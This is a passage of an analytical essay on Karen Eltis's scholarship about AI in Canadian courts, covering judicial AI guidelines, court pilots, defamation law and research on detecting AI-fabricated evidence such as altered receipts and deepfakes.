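The judge has not delegated the decision, but she has done what Felsky and Eltis specifically warn against under Guideline 4. The company may store the text or use it to train its models, and she can't be sure of getting it back. Even if she meant to replace the woman's name with initials before publication, the company already has the name, and it has the outcome before the parties do. Guideline 3 applies because privacy law may forbid the disclosure, and Guideline 1 applies because an outside company now holds part of her deliberations. The translation may also be wrong. For example,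 the program could turn an order into a recommendation by translating *doit payer* as "should pay" instead of "must pay".

A court following Guidelines 6 and 7 would have tested a secure translation tool and taught the judge to use it before she was in a hurry. Jessica Mach reports in *Canadian Lawyer survey* (2026) that the Federal Court gives its human translators AI tools and has a quality-control system for their work.

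### Explanations and checking

Guideline 5 requires any AI tool used in court applications to be able to give understandable explanations of its output, much as judges must give reasons. Eltis's work suggests that generative AI cannot meet this requirement. In *Déléguer l'autorité au système ?* (*McGill Law Journal*, 2024), she writes that a machine's reasoning is not understandable in the ordinary sense, because matching patterns is not necessarily a process of reflection that anyone can explain. She thinks that demanding transparency can create a false sense of security. A language model can generate an explanation when asked, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

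The two positions are compatible if Guideline 5 limits what courts may use AI for. A program that recommends bail conditions should be able to show which facts mattered and how much, and a court should not use a language model that can't do this for that task. A translation doesn't need such an explanation because a bilingual reader can compare it with the original. Eltis suggested an easier standard in the 2022 podcast, saying that judges don't need to know how a technology works but must be able to explain to people how they are using it for them. Courts could meet that standard with a language model, but a litigant who learns only that software summarised her evidence still can't know what the summary left out.

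Felsky and Eltis cite *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) on explanations, but the case gives them little support. They say it concerned an immigration decision made with input from generative AI. "Generative" appears to be a mistake, because the software at issue was Chinook, which immigration officers use to display and process applications in bulk. The immigration department describes Chinook as a tool based on Microsoft Excel, without AI. The judge accepted that AI had helped assemble the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision.

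However, the judge also held that the court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and did not require any explanation from the software. Eltis's article cites a more useful case, *Barre v. Canada* (2022), in which the Federal Court set aside an immigration decision mostly because the decision-maker gave inadequate reasons for refusing to look into the government's alleged use of facial recognition. Eltis also says that a Texas court found AI evaluations of teachers unconstitutional, but in the 2017 ruling she cites, the court only allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go ahead, and the school district later settled.

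Felsky and Eltis tell judges to verify what AI produces as far as possible, but concede in a footnote that "human verification of content may not be achievable" as models evolve. This is a serious problem for the ban on delegation, because a judge who adopts an answer she cannot check has in practice delegated the decision to the program, even though she remains formally responsible for it.

How serious the problem is depends on the task. A judge can check a citation in a few minutes by opening the case, but she can check a summary of 5,000 pages of evidence only by reading the evidence, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A workable rule would be to use AI only where a person can check the result in less time than the task itself would take. The first edition contains no such rule.

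### Private platforms and "poor man's justice"

In *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, Rizk quotes Eltis on the courts' dependence on private platforms and on a "poor man's justice" that replaces fair procedure in the name of efficiency. Eltis had also raised both worries in the podcast, and she develops them in her *McGill Law Journal* article.

Eltis describes the courts' relationship with technology companies since 2020 as a marriage of convenience without clear terms. Judges go through an appointment process and must answer for their decisions, but a company whose software influences a ruling does neither. Its business may also depend on collecting data that the court has a duty to protect. Eltis notes that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* had set fairly strict limits on how their AI suppliers could extract data, while courts had entered such partnerships without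 any conditions.

Her most original argument is that AI could produce more lawsuits, although courts are adopting it to clear their backlogs. Banks and large landlords used to ignore small debts because suing cost more than they could recover. Suppose 1,000 tenants each owe a landlord $80 in late fees. If the landlord sues, it expects to collect from 60 per cent of them, largely because many never respond, so each claim is worth $48 on average. If a claim costs $150 to prepare, the landlord won't sue. If software reduces the cost to $10, suing everyone would net about $38,000. Court fees would reduce this sum, though a landlord that wins can often recover them from the tenant. More tenants would then have to defend themselves, most of them without a lawyer.

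Eltis acknowledges that there is very little research on these effects, and she relies heavily on a *Wired* article by Keith Porcaro. The evidence since then is mixed. Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, reports that judges say self-represented people now file more material and that it takes more work to verify. AI seems to be adding to the courts' work, but at least some of the increase comes from the people Eltis expected to be harmed. Ward (2026), in *AI Isn’t Replacing Lawyers. But It’s Supercharging Institutions*, shares her fear for people facing eviction and debt collection, but this is an opinion piece and doesn't count cases. Testing her prediction would require comparing how many small claims banks and landlords filed before and after they adopted AI.

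Eltis also fears that AI will stop the law from changing, the danger she had illustrated with the Persons Case. Over time, lawyers and judges might treat AI's predictions as if they were the rule. She considers this much more dangerous in constitutional law than in contract law, where people often need predictability more than change. A judge who consults AI may also bring in arguments that neither side has made, the same problem that arose when the judge looked up the hedge online.

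Eltis's last concern is that judges will lose confidence in their own judgment, which she calls *dé-agencement*. Judges who disagree with a program's confident-sounding answer may wonder whether they know better, especially if administrators are tracking how quickly they work. Eltis relies on a study by Rachel Stern and colleagues of automation in Chinese courts. Chinese judges work under much tighter political control than Canadian ones, so the effect may be weaker in Canada.

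Eltis wants binding law to govern AI. She writes that everything must start from the law, and complains that institutions use codes of ethics to hide AI's troubling effects. Yet the Guidelines she co-wrote in the same year are advisory, and under Guideline 1 Parliament may not appoint an agency to enforce stronger rules. The courts could partly make up for this with binding rules of their own and strict contracts with suppliers. Parliament could also regulate the suppliers, much as AIDA would have done. That would address her worry about private companies more directly than the Guidelines can.

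### How courts have used the Guidelines

In spring 2026 Mach surveyed 51 Canadian courts for *Canadian Lawyer*, and 21 replied. Eleven said the Guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. Six of the eleven appear to be Nova Scotia courts that all followed the advice of one technology committee. The Supreme Court of Canada and the courts of appeal of British Columbia, Quebec and Yukon also follow the Guidelines.

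Only three courts had rules for law clerks, who do much of the research that judges rely on. British Columbia's Court of Appeal forbids its clerks to use generative AI for judicial work, with narrow exceptions such as reading the case summaries on CanLII, a free legal database. Yukon's Court of Appeal uses the same clerks and the same rules. Quebec's Court of Appeal let several judges test AI legal software. Worried by the results, it barred judges, clerks and other staff from using such software for the time being.

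In an experiment at the Superior Court of Quebec from December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges, about 11 per cent of the court, used Microsoft AI tools for translation, editing and legal research, but not for drafting rulings. The court required the data to stay in Canada, barred training on judges' inputs, and disabled web browsing. Eltis had recommended purchasing conditions of this kind in 2022.

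Of the judges who responded to the court's questions, 84 per cent found the tools useful and said the tools did not compromise their professional autonomy or judgment. This is some evidence against *dé-agencement*, but the judges were volunteers, the trial lasted only four months, and a judge who defers too readily to a program may not notice doing so. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations, or false statements generated by the AI, in 893 sessions, but that count can include only the errors somebody caught.

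The pilot also supports Eltis's worry about dependence. The court noted that a company's update to its tool can change how the tool behaves. The court has no AI expert of its own because it relies on Quebec's justice ministry for staff, and it has made no AI rules for its clerks because they are government employees. It expects generative AI to significantly affect the evidence parties present.

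## False content online and fabricated evidence in court, 2018 to 2026

An accurate statement can give people a false idea of someone if it leaves enough out. Eltis had already made this point about search engines, and in *Is “Truthtelling” Decontextualized Online Still Reasonable?* (2018) she applied it to defamation law, which protects people's reputations. The article, published in the *McGill Law Journal*, grew out of a 2017 paper of the same title that she wrote for the Law Commission of Ontario.

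### True statements that mislead

Her main example is a television report by the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, that showed a flyer by an anti-gay activist named Whatcott. For up to five seconds, the camera focused on the words "kill the homosexual". Whatcott had written them, but he argued that the flyer as a whole, including a disclaimer on its second page, meant the opposite. In 2015 a Saskatchewan judge found the clip defamatory because it made his views look considerably more extreme than they were. The province's Court of Appeal upheld that finding and reversed only the damages for malice.

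In the common-law provinces, a defendant can defeat a defamation claim by proving that the statement is true. Quebec has no separate defamation rules, so the plaintiff must prove fault, injury and a link between them under the general fault provision of its Civil Code. The judge asks whether a reasonable person would have made the statement in the circumstances, and truth is only one factor. A defendant may therefore have to pay for revealing a damaging truth without good reason, and may not be liable for a falsehood they reasonably repeated.

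Eltis wants the other provinces to move towards this approach. Plaintiffs would have to show that publishing the statement was unreasonable, and defendants would no longer have to prove that it was true. She thinks this would protect reputation better, because a judge could consider missing context and how far a post might spread. She also thinks it would protect free expression better, because the plaintiff would bear the burden of proof.

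Whatcott's case is a weak argument for the change because the judge reached this result under the common law. Eltis says the judge applied civil-law reasoning "unknowingly", but common-law judges already ask what impression a publication gives. Her proposal would make more difference where the impression is accurate, as in her example of someone who reveals a colleague's affair on a social network. The colleague's complaint is more about privacy than missing context.

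The proposal could also silence people with something important to say. Eltis writes that in most circumstances a reasonable person would not spread even true information online if it is likely to harm someone's reputation. An employee who warns others online that a manager harasses staff is spreading such information. Quebec law protects people with a serious and legitimate interest in speaking, but the employee might not know whether her interest qualifies until a judge decides. Under the common law, she knows that the truth will protect her if she can prove it.

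Eltis also wants search engines to be legally responsible for some of what they display. In *Duffy v. Google* (2015), an Australian court held Google potentially liable after it failed to act on Janice Duffy's complaints about defamatory results and search suggestions, one of which called her a "psychic stalker". Under the test Eltis takes from the case, a search engine has a month after a complaint to remove a defamatory page from its results. She prefers this to the European right to be forgotten, again because judges would decide, and she fears that the threat of huge fines makes platforms delete too much. But the Australian approach creates some of the same incentive to delete, because Google would have to respond to a complaint before any judge had ruled on it, and removing the link would usually be the safest choice.

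### Deepfakes and disinformation

A deepfake is an image, recording or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes pose a different problem for defamation law than Whatcott's flyer did, because their content is false and the difficulty is proving that it is. Eltis co-edits *Defamation Law*, a Thomson Reuters treatise that covers deepfakes and online defamation. CIFAR's biography of her says that more than 400 Canadian cases cite the treatise, but doesn't say which parts she wrote.

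Eltis has said little in public about disinformation as a threat to democracy, although the University of Ottawa lists democratic governance among her research interests. She comes closest in the defamation article, where she warns that distorted information online can instantly mislead "even the most educated", partly because no editor checks it. She adds that a false picture of someone can become part of the public record, which people then build on. Both remarks are about personal reputation, not elections or propaganda.

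### A free tool for checking evidence

Her most recent work in this area is on synthetic evidence, meaning documents, images, audio or video wholly or partly fabricated by AI and offered to a court. She belongs to a research team called Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that CIFAR announced the project in November 2025 with $700,000 in funding over two years, through a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its co-directors are Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo who also teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School. The University of Ottawa notice *Safeguarding courts from synthetic contents* includes Eltis among the project's leaders, but CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*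 lists her as a member.

The team plans to build a free, open-source tool that flags suspicious material for judges, court staff, lawyers and people without a lawyer. It is also meant to help with court filings that contain information invented by a language model. Experts can authenticate evidence, but few people in family or small claims court can afford to hire them. CIFAR says the tool should support human judgment, not replace it, which fits the Guidelines' ban on delegating decisions.

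Eltis told the University of Ottawa that "the integrity of evidence and the independence of the judiciary are paramount", and that recent cases showed an urgent need to maintain public trust and support access to justice. She did not explain how fake evidence threatens judicial independence. One possible answer draws on her worry about courts' dependence on private companies, since a judge might have to rely on a detector whose workings a company keeps secret. Open source code would help, provided that someone independent examines it.

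Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, reports that Grossman distinguishes between acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence. If both sides know that software has enhanced a video, they can argue about whether the software is reliable, and courts have rules for that. Disputes are much harder to resolve when one parent in a custody case plays a recording of the other screaming at the children, and the other says it never happened. The planned tool is mainly for disputes like this one.

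### What existing detectors miss

The team needs examples of real and fake evidence to build a detector. In June 2026 eleven researchers, including Eltis, released *The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus for Detecting AI-Generated Evidence*. It covers documents such as receipts and administrative records, according to PulseAugur's *New datasets tackle AI-generated evidence in legal settings*.

*A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and eleven others, including Eltis, describes a companion collection of 1,505 images from surveillance cameras, dashboard cameras and ordinary consumer photography. Of these, 720 are authentic. AI changed the conditions of the scene, such as the weather or lighting, in 349 images, changed a particular element in 301, for example by removing a person or adding damage to a car, and generated the other 135 from scratch.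 The team mostly used image tools from OpenAI, Google and Adobe, with the kind of instructions a non-expert might type. Both papers are largely computer science, and a list of authors doesn't show who did what, so the results should be credited to the team rather than to Eltis in particular.

The team tested four publicly available detectors on the photographs without training them on the collection. The best, called D3, caught 47 per cent of the manipulated images and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the authentic ones. Given one image of each kind, it would rate the manipulated one as more suspicious about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This fell to 55 per cent on dashcam images. A few images that people had carefully edited by hand went undetected.

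A warning from D3 would be less reliable in court than in the test, because slightly more than half of the test images were manipulated and the share in real cases is probably much lower. If 50 of every 1,000 photographs filed in court were fake, D3 would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 213 of the 950 real ones, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be false. A clean result would lower the chance that a photograph was fake only slightly, from 5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

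### A receipt with one altered digit

Small edits are a particular problem. A tenant might pay a plumber $180 for an emergency repair, photograph the receipt, use an AI program to change the 1 to a 7, and sue her landlord for $780. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) presents a set of test images in which AI has altered a number on a receipt or form, and describes such changes as the highest-risk scenario for financial fraud.

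A detector trained on wholly generated images looks for traces that AI leaves across the whole picture, but nearly all of the tenant's photograph is real. A simple detector might divide the photograph into 500 equal patches, score each from 0 to 1, and call the image fake if the average is above 0.5. If the 499 untouched patches score 0.1 and the one with the new digit scores 0.9, the average is 0.1016, barely higher than for the original receipt. Real detectors are more complicated, and some editing programs redraw the entire image and may leave traces everywhere, but a small edit can similarly have little effect on an overall score.

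A detector that examined each part of the receipt separately would have a better chance. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) reports that traces of AI are unevenly spread across document images and that text-dense areas give the best clues. But current detectors remain unreliable on documents, especially on edited files that were created on a computer, such as PDF invoices, rather than photographed.

The landlord may be able to check the receipt without a detector. If it lists labour, tax and a total, the altered figure may no longer match the others. He can also ask the plumber for a copy, or ask the tenant for the bank record of her payment. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends similar checks, such as comparing a screenshot of a transfer with the accounts or a picture of a contract with the signed original. These checks work however good the forgery looks, as long as an independent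 record exists. If the tenant paid in cash and the plumber keeps no copies, the court has little evidence beyond the photograph and what people say.

### How people and AI models compare

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study from outside the CIFAR project, tested whether people could do better. The researchers built SLED-1400, a collection of 200 authentic photographs of the sort people file in civil disputes and 1,200 AI-generated counterparts from six image generators. They showed 136 people without forensic training 20 images each, half of them fake. Participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time, excluding "unsure" answers. They did no better than chance on images from the two hardest generators.

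Four general-purpose AI models judged the same images. They never called an authentic photograph fake, but on average they caught only 44 per cent of the fakes, and only 5.9 per cent of those made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, the hardest to detect. The people mistook authentic images for fakes about as often as they missed fakes. They did worst with genuine receipts, calling 51.3 per cent of them fake, often because of creases or warping that are normal in thermal paper. A person might therefore be more likely than an AI model to reject a tenant's genuine but crumpled receipt.

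These results may not carry over directly to judges. A judge also has testimony and other exhibits to consider, and usually nobody has told her that some of the images are fake. Participants wrote 98 per cent of their comments in Chinese, so they were probably not typical of Canadian litigants. All the fakes in SLED-1400 were wholly generated, so the study doesn't show how well people or models would spot a single altered digit.

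Tan and colleagues propose combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and records of where a file came from, because people and models tend to miss different images. People were sometimes right when most of the models were wrong, and vice versa, but both groups were wrong on 15.2 per cent of the images. Adding more models would help less, since all four missed the same 38.8 per cent of the fakes.

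### Can the project's tool keep up?

Detectors tend to fall behind the programs that make fakes. *DF26* (September 2026) reported that both people and current detectors performed near chance on a new set of AI-generated videos of people speaking in public. Yuntian Deng, who works on the technical side of the CIFAR project, compared the task to "hitting a moving target" in CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025). Grossman said two years is enough to build a basic working version of the tool but not a permanent solution, and that she was already thinking about funding after the grant ends. The team plans contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past the tool.

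Grossman's main reply is that the tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. She said people who bring fake videos to family court use their phones and whatever free program they find, so a tool that catches those fakes would still help courts. This is reasonable, but an unskilled forger's fake may no longer be crude. Google's generator was the hardest to detect in SLED-1400, and the team's own photographs came mostly from ordinary consumer tools. Still, the poor results so far are for detectors that others built. A detector trained on the new collections may do better, at least until the generators change again.

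False alarms can harm honest people. Grossman says that existing commercial tools often produce them and are biased against people who are not native English speakers. She wants the new tool to give a confidence score and the reasons for it, such as an odd shadow or a suspicious time stamp. SLED-1400 shows how difficult this will be, because the AI models were generally less accurate when they reported higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time at a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29 per cent at 7. When it classified an image as real, it nearly always gave a stock explanation, such as natural lighting or no visible AI traces. A confidence score would help a judge only if the team had checked that it matched the tool's actual accuracy on the kind of evidence in the case.

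A detector's error rate on one set of images may not hold for another, including the images in a court case. One detector, UnivFD, caught about a third of the manipulated images in the CIFAR collection but none of the 1,200 fakes in SLED-1400. Different settings may explain part of the gap.

Watermarks, which label an image as AI-generated, offer only partial help. Grossman points out that people can remove them from fakes or add them to genuine files, and that building a common standard into every phone and camera would take years.

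Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". A parent recorded screaming at the children can now claim that AI made the recording. Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026), in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, warn that people will lose confidence in courts if they believe that fabricated evidence can win or that judges will dismiss real proof as fake. They add that a deepfake in *Mendones*, a California case, was detected because its maker had used obsolete technology.

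Grossman advises lawyers and judges to be sceptical without becoming cynical, and to verify recordings before accepting them. A detector could increase the liar's dividend if judges treated every warning as proof, because a false warning would seem to support a parent who denies a real recording. A judge would be safer treating a warning as a reason to ask for the original file, the phone that recorded it or a witness. The honest parent would still lose time and perhaps money, and if the phone is lost and nobody else was in the room, the judge may have to decide mainly on which parent she believes.
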